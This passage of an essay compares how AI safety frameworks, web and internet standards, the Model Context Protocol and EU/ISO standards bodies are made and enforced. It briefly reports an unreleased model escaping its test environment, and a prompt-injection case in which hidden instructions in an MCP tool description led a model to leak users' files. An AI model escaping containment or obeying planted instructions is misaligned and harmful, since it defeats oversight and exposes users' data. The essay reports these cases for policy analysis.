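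Companies can also keep their voluntary promises separate from their legal duties. OpenAI has named its Frontier Governance Framework, rather than its Preparedness Framework, as the document it must follow under SB 53, so a breach of the Preparedness Framework alone would probably not break that part of the law. The Frontier Governance Framework does include a promise not to release a model if the remaining risk is too high.

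### A real pause

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% to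 computing costs.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

This pause is the best evidence so far that a frontier laboratory will slow down for safety. A threshold written in advance was one of the reasons for it, so the framework was more than public relations. But the pause also followed an actual escape that the existing framework had not prevented, and OpenAI alone decided how long to stop. By the end of September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was also writing a new framework to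 make this a regular practice.

### Did the framework crowd out other approaches?

In May 2023, before anyone had published a responsible scaling policy, Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Another proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, noted that ARC Evals had tested GPT-4, Claude and Claude 2 without finding dangerous capabilities, but that nobody had settled what developers should do if a later test did find them. It suggested that all frontier developers should then pause certain work together. This would have addressed the problem that Anthropic cited in 2026, but competitors would have needed to trust one another and avoid breaking antitrust law.

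Some people worried from the start that voluntary frameworks would displace stronger measures. In October 2023 ARC Evals edited its post after readers feared it would seem to offer the policies as a good substitute for regulation. The revised post says the policies are not a substitute "now or in the future" and that voluntary commitments will probably be insufficient.

Events in California suggest that politics did more than early adoption to weaken the alternatives. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Wiener that combined written safety protocols with liability for serious harm, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 kept the published framework and dropped most of the liability. The framework survived partly because it required less of companies, and the largest ones had already written theirs.

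Those documents still give this approach an advantage. Khan points out that lawmakers can introduce transparency rules quickly because templates already exist, including the laboratories' own frameworks. By contrast, nobody has agreed on how to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that companies' discretion under the EU's system and their role in setting standards could weaken the limits on AI agents.

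In June 2026 the companies proposed stronger measures. OpenAI asked Congress to turn the three state laws into a national one that would override the states. The federal government would have to evaluate frontier models before release but couldn't block them, and a company could release its model if the evaluators missed their deadline. The plan also included liability for severe harm, which Khan criticises as a single principle with no workable standard. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release. That is close to licensing, so the early frameworks evidently haven't made licensing unthinkable.

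OpenAI's plan could still entrench the original approach. If Congress overrode the state laws before the federal tests existed, companies might face neither for some years. The plan's annual audits would also check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

Early adoption may have had more influence on which harms count as safety problems. Two companies outside the Forum had broader lists than its members: Cohere's policy covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's covers large-scale discrimination. The state laws and OpenAI's national plan concentrate on catastrophes, as ARC Evals and Anthropic did in 2023. OpenAI's plan leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. Khan notes that these concerns drive most AI regulation, and that OpenAI doesn't say what rules would cover them once Congress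 had overridden the states.

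## What does the history of web standards show about small founding groups?

ARC Evals' idea went from a blog post to a Californian law in a little over two years. The history of internet standards shows what happens over a much longer period after a few friends write the first draft. Steve Crocker, Vint Cerf and Jon Postel, who wrote many of the earliest rules, all went to Van Nuys High School in Los Angeles and later worked together as graduate students at UCLA. In April 1969 Crocker circulated the first "Request for Comments", or RFC, a memo on how computers should communicate over the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet. He chose the modest title so that students wouldn't seem to be giving orders.

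### Jon Postel's list of numbers

Postel edited the RFCs for about 28 years, until his death in October 1998. He also kept the list of numbers that computers use to tell one network service from another. Each service needs its own number, but it hardly matters which one it gets. In May 1972, in RFC 349, Postel proposed "a czar (me ?)" to hand the numbers out. Nobody elected him, but people accepted him because he was careful and everyone needed a single list.

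This worked less well once the entries were worth money. In 1995 the company Network Solutions began charging for domain names, and people soon fought over who controlled them. In January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of eight of the internet's thirteen root servers, the computers at the top of the domain name system, and asked them to take their master list from him instead of Network Solutions. All eight agreed. Postel called it a test, but Ira Magaziner, a White House adviser, told him to reverse it, and he did. Later that year a new non-profit, ICANN, took over the job under an agreement with the US government.

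The operators had good reason to trust Postel, and the test did no harm. But governments and businesses depended on the system by then, and they had never agreed to let one engineer redirect most of it by email.

Internet engineers had already rebelled against a small committee of their own. In June 1992 the Internet Architecture Board, a group of senior engineers, backed a plan to base the internet's next addressing system on an ISO protocol. This angered many people in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body where engineers write internet standards, because the Board had not consulted them. At the IETF's meeting that July, David Clark of MIT said that the engineers rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". The IETF then moved the final approval of standards from the Board to another committee, and let a nominating committee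 of randomly selected volunteers choose leaders.

"Running code" means working software. Under the IETF's current rules, a specification can become a full Internet Standard only if at least two independent implementations work together. "Rough consensus" is harder to define. Pete Resnick explains in RFC 7282 (2014) that a group's chair should ask whether the group has properly dealt with each objection, not how many people hold it. A flaw that nobody has answered can block a proposal even if only five people point it out and a hundred support the proposal. Once the group has answered an objection, five people who want to go ahead can do so even if a hundred others keep repeating it.

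This is a good defence against the shared errors of a close group, since one outsider with a sound argument can delay everyone else. But it depends on a fair chair and on questions that people can settle, such as whether two programs can exchange messages.

### How the browser makers took over HTML

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 1994 to look after its standards. The W3C has paying members and formal procedures. By 2004 it had largely stopped developing HTML, the language of web pages. Bicking's *Is W3C a loving mother?* reports that Steven Pemberton, who worked on HTML at the W3C, said the consortium had declared HTML dead six years earlier. The W3C wanted people to move to a family of stricter languages, which required a browser to stop and report an error if it found even one in a page. Most existing pages contained errors.

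The makers of the Opera and Mozilla browsers wanted to extend HTML instead, so that old pages would keep working. They made their case at a W3C workshop in San Jose on 1 and 2 June 2004. In their paper, which SitePoint quotes, they warned of a "rising threat of single-vendor solutions". The most obvious such vendor was Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer then had over 90% of the browser market.

About 60 people attended, according to the W3C (2004). They voted 19 to 0 to work on combining the newer languages, mainly for mobile phones. Ian Hickson of Opera then asked whether the W3C should extend HTML and related standards for web applications, and lost by 11 votes to 8. A narrower version of his question lost by 14 to 8. (The two results are easy to confuse: the W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*, an archived wiki page, gives 8 to 14 as the result for the broader question.)

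These were non-binding straw polls, and most workshop participants didn't vote on Hickson's question. The blog post *3270 Redux* (2004) argues that the proposal never had much hope, given the workshop's scope and participants. But the W3C took the result seriously and announced that it did not intend to put resources into the idea.

On 4 June, two days after the workshop, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera announced the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). According to O'Reilly's history of HTML5, they could either give up or continue outside the W3C. The group had nine members, all invited, and Hickson was its editor. Anyone could join the mailing list and argue with him, but he decided what went into the text, and only the nine members could remove him.

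They already knew one another and the web's standards. Dave Hyatt had helped start Firefox at Mozilla before moving to Apple to work on the Safari browser. Håkon Wium Lie of Opera had first proposed CSS, the language that controls how pages look, and worked at the W3C.

The WHATWG's most useful work was the dull task of specifying how browsers should read faulty pages. Browsers had always interpreted such pages in different ways. Hickson and his colleagues studied what browsers did and wrote step-by-step rules for reading any page, however badly written. Programmers could then make a new browser display old pages without having to copy Internet Explorer's behaviour by trial and error.

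In October 2006 Berners-Lee admitted that the attempt to move the whole web to the stricter languages at once had failed. The W3C set up a new HTML group in March 2007, and in May the group adopted the WHATWG's text as its starting point, with Hickson and Hyatt as editors. The W3C stopped work on XHTML 2, the rival language, at the end of 2009.

The partnership broke down because the WHATWG wanted to revise HTML continuously, while the W3C wanted finished editions. From 2012 the two bodies maintained separate versions, and browser makers followed the WHATWG's. On 28 May 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing its own version and leave the standard to the WHATWG. By then the WHATWG had a patent policy and a steering group made up of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

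This is a strong example in favour of small founding groups, because a small group of friends and former colleagues was right and a more formal body with wider membership was wrong. The founders had little market power in 2004, so they couldn't impose their text. They had to persuade Microsoft and millions of web developers, and they did it largely by writing a specification that worked with existing web pages.

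Hickson acknowledged that browser makers had a veto over everything, because a specification that they didn't implement was "nothing but a work of fiction". A later W3C document on HTML's design principles puts users first in any conflict, ahead of web authors, browser makers and the people who write specifications. But users had no veto, and some were worse off as a result. Hickson dropped "longdesc", a feature that links a picture to a long description for blind readers, partly because few sites used it correctly. Accessibility advocates argued for years to get it back, and in 2015 the W3C published it as a separate extension.

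### Do Not Track

Browser makers and users both benefit when pages display properly, but companies would have lost money by complying with Do Not Track. Again, a few people wrote the first version quickly. In 2009 the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a prototype for Firefox that added a short message to every request the browser made, asking sites not to track the user. The US Federal Trade Commission supported the idea in December 2010, and the main browsers soon added the setting. In September 2011 the W3C set up a working group to define what it meant.

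The group included privacy advocates, browser makers and advertising companies, who could not agree on what counted as tracking. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about what people read across sites. Advertisers were willing to stop showing some targeted advertisements, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research.

In February 2012 the main American advertising alliance promised to honour the Do Not Track signal. A few months later Microsoft announced that the next Internet Explorer would send it by default. Advertisers objected that a default didn't express anyone's choice. They also stood to lose far more money if most browsers sent the signal automatically. Roy Fielding, an editor of the specification, wrote a change to the popular Apache server software to make it ignore the signal from Internet Explorer. The alliance left the working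 group in September 2013. The group closed in January 2019 because it had found too little use of its specification to justify further work.

Do Not Track failed despite wide participation and a signal that a programmer could add in an afternoon. A site that ignored the signal still worked perfectly, and the user couldn't tell.

A later signal was more effective because it had legal backing. In 2020 a group of researchers, publishers and browser makers launched Global Privacy Control, which is technically very similar to the earlier one. California's rules treat it as a legally valid request not to sell a person's data. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things.

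### Encrypted Media Extensions

Companies badly wanted Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard that lets browsers play films protected by digital locks. Its editors worked for Google, Microsoft and Netflix. When they proposed it in 2012, Hickson, who by then also worked at Google, called it unethical. The leading browsers supported it anyway. Mozilla disliked it but agreed to support it in 2014 because it feared losing users who wanted to watch films.

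The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had joined the W3C largely to fight the proposal. American law can punish people who break digital locks, even for a lawful purpose. The EFF therefore asked W3C members to promise not to use that law against security researchers who reported flaws or people who adapted films for disabled viewers, but the companies did not agree.

Berners-Lee approved the standard without such a promise in July 2017, and the EFF forced the first appeal vote in the W3C's history. In September, 108 members voted for the standard, 57 voted against it, and 20 abstained. The W3C published it on 18 September, and the EFF resigned the same day.

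Berners-Lee reasonably argued that film companies would have used digital locks anyway, and that the standard replaced browser plug-ins that were often worse for security and privacy. But browsers had added the feature years before the vote, so rejecting the standard would have withheld the W3C's name without removing the feature from anyone's computer. The EFF couldn't do what the WHATWG's founders had done when they lost in 2004, because it didn't make a browser that people would use to watch films.

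### robots.txt and AI crawlers

Martijn Koster, an engineer in Britain, proposed robots.txt in 1994, after badly behaved crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) overloaded websites, including his own. A site's owner puts a text file at a fixed address, listing the parts of the site that crawlers should not visit. Koster discussed the idea on a mailing list and wrote it up that June, warning readers that the rule was "not enforced by anybody".

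Most large crawlers followed robots.txt for nearly three decades. Complying was a small burden, and search engines depended on websites as much as websites depended on them for visitors. Site owners could also check their logs to see whether a crawler had fetched a forbidden page, and then block that crawler. In September 2022 the IETF published the rules as RFC 9309, written by Koster and three people from Google.

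AI training has made the bargain less attractive for websites. A crawler that collects text for a chatbot may send the site no visitors, and the chatbot may answer questions that used to bring people to the site. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the sources of C4, a large collection of web text used for training. They found that in a single year, sites that supplied more than a quarter of the text from C4's most important sources had used robots.txt to block AI crawlers completely.

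Robots.txt is also clumsy for this purpose because it names crawlers instead of uses. A publisher who wants to refuse training has to find out what each company's crawler is called and what it does. According to a report from an Internet Architecture Board workshop, published by the RFC Editor in 2026, publishers also have to watch for new companies and policy changes.

The IETF tried to solve this in the open. According to its *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025), it chartered a working group on AI preferences in January 2025 and aimed to finish that August. When the group asked for final objections, it received so many that the attempt failed. According to IETF slides from a meeting that November, newcomers had joined and nobody had realised how strong the disagreements were. The group postponed its deadline by a year.

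By March 2026 the group had removed many of the disputed terms from its draft, but its co-chair Mark Nottingham said it made little progress between meetings, according to IETF minutes (2026). It missed the August 2026 deadline as well. In their September draft for the group, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, Keller and Thomson (2026) warn that the text does not reflect consensus.

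The draft would let a site allow or refuse three uses. "AI training" means changing the learned parameters of a generative model. "AI use" means feeding such a model a page that the user didn't supply directly, as when a chatbot looks something up. "Search" means helping people find the page, with a link and perhaps an excerpt, but no summary. If a company finds two conflicting statements about the same page, it should assume the more restrictive one applies.

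On 30 October 2026 four large companies went ahead with a simpler version. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a ten-page proposal of which he was the only author, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it. In Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a site names a purpose in the place where robots.txt normally names a crawler. To refuse AI training for the whole site, it would write:

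```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

A draft like this has no formal standing. Anyone may send one to the IETF, and more than 1,000 arrive each year. Cooper (2026), who chaired the IETF from 2017 to 2021, argues in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the signal could still become a de facto standard, whatever the working group decides, if four such large companies support it and websites start using it.

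The small group was quick partly because the large working group had already done some of the hardest work. Kelley took his definition of AI training from the working group, which had argued about it for a long time. His proposal also has the advantage that many existing crawlers could read it with little change.

It leaves out the option many publishers want most, which is to appear in search results without supplying text for AI answers. Cooper finds this notable because Google and Microsoft, which together have almost the whole web search market, had both signed up. The working group was still arguing about "AI use" in November, so the companies had no agreed definition to borrow. But the group had mostly settled the definition of search, and the companies didn't use that either.

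The companies will also apply the signal differently. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will also use it to keep sites out of Gemini answers that cite web pages. Google plans to start honouring the signal in early 2027. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and stop accepting its older opt-out on 1 March, so sites that rely on the old method must switch or lose their protection. OpenAI and Anthropic had not given dates.

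OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have a further reason to comply, because they promised to respect machine-readable preferences. But publishers will struggle to check compliance. A crawler that breaks an ordinary robots.txt rule leaves a trace when it fetches the page. Under the new signal, a company may still fetch the page for search, and outsiders can't see whether it later uses the text for training. The working group won't solve this problem, because its charter, set out in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training.

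### The Model Context Protocol

In AI, the Model Context Protocol has come closest to matching HTML's success. Two Anthropic engineers designed it, borrowing ideas from a Microsoft protocol that connects programming languages to code editors. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, four months after the release, followed by Google in April and Microsoft in May. By the time Anthropic gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation that December, developers had published more than 10,000 servers, which are programs that give AI models access to tools or data.

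Rivals could adopt the standard without trusting Anthropic because the specification and code were public. If Anthropic had changed the rules to favour Claude, the others could have copied the previous version and continued without Anthropic. Each company that joined also gave programmers more reason to write servers, which made joining more attractive to other companies.

Security spread less easily. The first version had no standard way for a server to check who was connecting over the internet, and the designers added one in March 2025. In April, researchers at Invariant Labs showed that a malicious server could hide instructions in a tool's description and trick a model into leaking a user's private files.

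Under the specification, developers should get the user's consent before a model acts, and a person should always be able to refuse. But the specification also states that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles". A program must format its messages correctly to connect, but it can connect without ever asking for consent, and some users may prefer a program that doesn't ask because it interrupts them less. The same people wrote both sets of rules and published them in the same document, so who the founders were doesn't explain why only the formatting rules are enforced.

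### Would a safety standard spread in the same way?

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, think the internet's experience is a good guide for AI. They argue that private standards, which experts develop through open procedures and companies adopt voluntarily, are the best realistic way to govern AI. In their view, no real institution can be democratic, expert and fast at once, so it's unfair to reject standards for falling short of that ideal. They also expect competition between standards to show which work best. They accept that industry may capture the process and that companies may ignore the standards, but think good design and government support can reduce both problems.

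Competition worked for HTML, where HTML5 beat a worse official standard. But companies chose HTML5 because it was useful to them, and they might choose a safety standard because it is cheap to comply with.

Suppose adopting a shared format costs a company 5 and is worth 2 to it for every other company that uses the format. If k others use it, the company gains 2k − 5. Suppose a safety precaution also costs 5, but is worth 2 to the company (perhaps by preventing some embarrassing accidents) and much more to the public. The company's gain is then 2 − 5 = −3, however many others take the precaution.

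| Other companies that have adopted it | Gain from the format | Gain from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −3 |
| 1 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 |
| 10 | 15 | −3 |

No company wants to be the first to adopt the format. But if four companies adopt it together, each has three partners, so all four benefit, and every later company gains even more by joining. A small founding group can therefore start the format spreading without further effort. If the same four companies all took the safety precaution, a fifth would have no more reason to follow than the four had to begin.

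A penalty can fill the gap. If a breach has probability q of being discovered and the company then loses F, it will comply when qF is at least 3. F must therefore be at least 3 if every breach is discovered, and at least 30 if only one in ten is. California's fines look small by this measure, since delaying a major model could cost a company far more. The loss can also come from customers or a damaged reputation, but only if people find out about the breach.

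Some safety standards do work like the format. The Frontier Model Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks becomes more useful as more companies use it, because a warning from one company then means the same thing to the others. Shared forms for reporting tests or incidents work the same way. This fits the history of frontier safety frameworks, whose vocabulary and layout spread widely while the promise to pause weakened.

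AI safety groups could also apply the IETF's demand for running code to their tests. Two teams that haven't spoken to each other could run the same test on the same model and see whether they get the same result. If they don't, the instructions are too vague to be a standard. Agreement wouldn't prove that the test measures real danger, though, because both teams could be wrong about the model. Running code is stronger evidence for an internet protocol, because the protocol's purpose is to let programs exchange messages correctly, and running them shows whether they do.

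Web standards are also public. Anyone can read HTML's specification, write a browser from it, or copy the text and change it. AI companies publish their safety frameworks, and outsiders can read and improve them. Outsiders can't always read the safety tests, because publishing some of them would be dangerous or let developers train their models on the answers.

The right to copy a standard is also much more useful to those who can implement the copy. The WHATWG's founders could leave the W3C because they made browsers. The W3C later used its legal right to publish its own version of HTML, but browser makers ignored it. In AI, only the companies that train the models can put a rival safety standard into practice. A university or a consumer group could write a stricter framework, but it would have no frontier model to apply it to.

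Still, the web has some safety standards with real force. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, which specialised companies issue. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created more than 500 false certificates. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. Browser makers also pushed websites to adopt encryption. From July 2018 Google's Chrome labelled every unencrypted site "Not secure". By then Let's Encrypt, a service that people from Mozilla, the EFF and the University of Michigan had helped to found, was issuing free certificates.

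In both cases a company that ignored the safety rule lost access to users, much as it would have for breaking the format. In AI, cloud companies could enforce a similar rule by refusing to host models that had not been independently tested, and large customers could do so by refusing to buy them. But DigiNotar did not own a browser, whereas three of the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, train frontier models themselves and have seats on the Frontier Model Forum's board.

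## Do formal standards bodies do better?

A formal standards body lets a university or a consumer group help write a standard without owning a frontier model. The main international committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), part of a joint committee of ISO and IEC. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and DIN in Germany. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 full members and 25 observers.

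### From proposal to ballot

A project usually starts when a national body proposes it. The other members vote on whether to go ahead, and at least five must promise to supply experts. Those experts write a draft in a working group, national bodies send comments, and the group records how it dealt with each one. After one or more rounds of comments, every full member has one vote on the finished text. The text passes if at least two-thirds of the full members voting support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If all 45 full members voted and nobody else did, twelve could block a standard that the other 33 wanted. The process takes 18 to 36 months.

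Members should reach consensus before they vote. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition from any important stakeholder group on an important point. This resembles the IETF's rough consensus, except that countries make the final decision instead of the people in the room.

Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. In each country a "mirror committee" of companies, academics and others agrees on a national position, and a delegation takes it to the European meetings. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote that gives larger countries more weight. Small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions each have one EU-recognised organisation at JTC 21. They can join the discussion but can't vote.

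### Harmonised standards and their delays

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a body such as CEN writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. If the Commission approves the text, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard gain a presumption of conformity with that law. They may comply in another way, but following the standard is usually easier. The standard's wording matters more because the AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

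In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by 2025. The first to reach the Official Journal seems to have been EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk systems, about 41 months after the request. The Commission announced this on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

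One cause of the delay was an argument over whether to reuse ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that it held up work on quality management for over a year. The international standard deals with risks to an organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. If a hiring tool unfairly rejected disabled applicants, a company that thought only about organisational risk could weigh the harm to them against its own profits, which the Act does not intend.

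Some people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of deliberately dragging out the work. That is possible, but the disagreement was real. The European Commission later examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for this part of the Act.

The delay had other causes too. The Act's text wasn't final until 2024, so the committee spent its first year working to requirements that were still changing. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. People in AI standards work told Roberts and Ziosi that efforts to include more participants had also slowed progress, because newcomers reopened questions that the others had nearly settled.

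In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC approved emergency measures. Small groups of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the formal vote if its public enquiry went well. Under pressure, the formal bodies also turned to a few insiders, although outsiders could still comment on the drafts.

The EU also postponed the rules themselves. Governments gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A slow standards body can therefore delay the law it is supposed to support, and people harmed by high-risk systems in the meantime have less protection.

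All this work concerns high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and education. The Commission's request doesn't cover the dangers of frontier models, so the European committee hasn't yet faced the questions that frontier safety frameworks address.

### Who sits on the committees?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee on their profiles or whom others described as taking part. It added a few from sources such as conference programmes and found 143 people in all.

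| Whom they represent | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

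The count may overstate the commercial share. Consultants use LinkedIn to find clients and civil servants mostly don't, so consultants were probably more likely to mention the committee online. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely to do so than others.

The European Commission's account of who takes part has changed. In early 2025 it accepted that most participants came from industry. A year later, replying to a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, it cited a survey by the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many members answered or whether some of the independents were consultants.

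Both counts could be roughly right. The Commission has said that more than 200 experts take part. If there were exactly 200, and Corporate Europe Observatory correctly classified the 143 it counted, then companies and consultancies would account for between 39% and 68% of the committee, depending on how many of the other 57 they employed.

The national committees are better evidence, because they decide how each country votes and a few publish their membership. Industry holds more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch committees. Only 4% of the French members and two of the 89 British members come from civil society.

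### Why open doors don't bring equal presence

Anyone can join a national standards body by paying its fee, but participation takes a lot of time, and experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One person Roberts and Ziosi interviewed compared well-paid company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. A member of one non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents.

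A multinational can also join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". If their opinions are perfectly correlated, the seven count as only one independent person under the formula for groups of experts, but they can influence seven national positions.

The EU tries to make up for some of this with grants. Its four recognised organisations together receive an average of about €4.2 million a year for work on all kinds of standards, from toys to machinery. The Frontier Model Forum had $3 million in 2025 for frontier AI alone.

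The money has helped. Small Business Standards, one of the four, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions' representative leads a group on widening participation. About 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), they included people from consumer and equality organisations and a children's rights group.

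Few members of any committee do much of the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow its work and at most five write the standards. By that account, a formal standard also starts with a small network, but other people can comment on the draft, and national bodies can vote it down, before it takes effect.

Formal standards bodies also draw on a different network from the one that founded the AI safety coalitions. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from formal standards work because they had no tradition of taking part and little reason to learn how. The most influential companies there are older ones, such as Microsoft and IBM, which have done standards work for decades.

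Formal procedure doesn't guarantee openness. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents private, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal who said what, or who the speaker works for, without consent. The Frontier Model Forum at least names its board members and their employers.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Commission answered that it didn't hold a list of the experts' employers, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission properly reviews standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman urged the Commission to press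 the standards bodies to be more open.

### The WTO's six principles

Under a 1995 agreement, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) should base their technical regulations on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2000 a WTO committee set out six principles for the bodies that write international standards. SC 42 meets some of these principles better than others.

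| Principle | What it asks for | SC 42's record |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Early notice of work and time to comment | National bodies see and comment on drafts, but the public sees much less |
| Openness | Access for standards bodies from all WTO members at every stage | 70 countries take part or observe |
| Impartiality and consensus | No privilege for any supplier, country or region | Each country has one vote, but large companies can influence several |
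| Effectiveness and relevance | Standards that meet real needs and keep up with technology | Some companies, including Anthropic, use ISO/IEC 42001, but few use most of the others |
| Coherence | No duplication of other international bodies' work | ISO and IEC work together, but the engineers' association IEEE has its own standard on AI bias |
| Development dimension | Help for developing countries to take part | Members from poorer countries send small delegations and often abstain |

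A frontier safety framework would fail most of these tests, since one company writes it. The Forum's jailbreak scale is more transparent because of its comment period, but only member companies decide the final text.

The WTO wrote the principles to prevent unfair barriers to trade, so they mainly protect countries and exporters. A committee could hear every country fairly and still include no consumers, patients or workers.

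### Who wins in global standard-setting?

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied why some companies got the international rules they preferred while others had to pay to change their products or their accounts. They surveyed companies in the United States and several European countries about product standards from ISO and IEC and accounting standards from a private board in London.

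Besides having technical skill and economic power, the winners learned of proposals early, when a draft was still easy to change, and presented a united position. How well they could do this depended on how standard-setting worked in their own country. For products, most European countries have one national body that gathers domestic views and passes them to ISO and IEC. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, so American companies often heard about a proposal late and disagreed among themselves. In accounting, American companies had the advantage because the United States had a single strong standard-setter and Europe had many weaker ones.

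For AI, the American companies on JTC 21 seem to have got around their disadvantage in product standards. They join national bodies through their European branches and so use the same orderly system that once favoured their rivals. This is an inference from the membership figures, since Büthe and Mattli's surveys long predate this work.

The point about timing is well supported. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in 2024 closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of those texts, and six of those editors represented companies. European participants who joined later, including most civil society groups, therefore started with drafts that others had written.

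### Should formal bodies leave the frontier alone?

Roberts and Ziosi think that formal bodies should mostly set standards for established problems, which they call "trailing-edge" issues, and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster groups. For example, ISO could describe how a company should organise its risk management, while MLCommons or a government institute writes the tests and updates them as models change.

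They considered two alternatives. The first was for newer organisations to replace the formal bodies, as the IETF largely did for the internet. But AI safety rules need more outside pressure than internet standards did, and governments can supply it through ISO standards, which they already know how to use in regulation. The second was for formal bodies to speed up, but that could weaken the careful search for consensus that makes their standards valuable, and they would probably still be slower than everyone else.

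This division of labour makes sense for tests, which soon go out of date. It also fits the European record so far, because the first harmonised standard covers quality management, a long-established subject.

But the longest fight over that standard was about whose risks should count, and engineers' decades of experience with quality management didn't settle it. Such experience doesn't settle what is fair either. American regulators use a rule of thumb under which a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. If an employer accepts 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 84% and the process passes. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said British equality law would not allow a company to rely on this rule. More time won't produce a single technical answer when countries disagree about what is fair.

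The proposal also leaves some of the most important choices with the fast groups. A formal standard might tell a company to set a threshold for biological risk, while an industry coalition decides how high it should be. The coalition's decision could then gain credibility from a standards body whose members never discussed it. This division of work would be safer if the fast groups wrote the tests and a more representative body or a legislature decided how much risk to accept.

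Mueller and Yoo have more confidence in private standards. They compare these standards with real government regulation, not with an ideal, and think the standards are better at letting different approaches compete, drawing on experts and a wide range of participants, adapting quickly, and working across borders.

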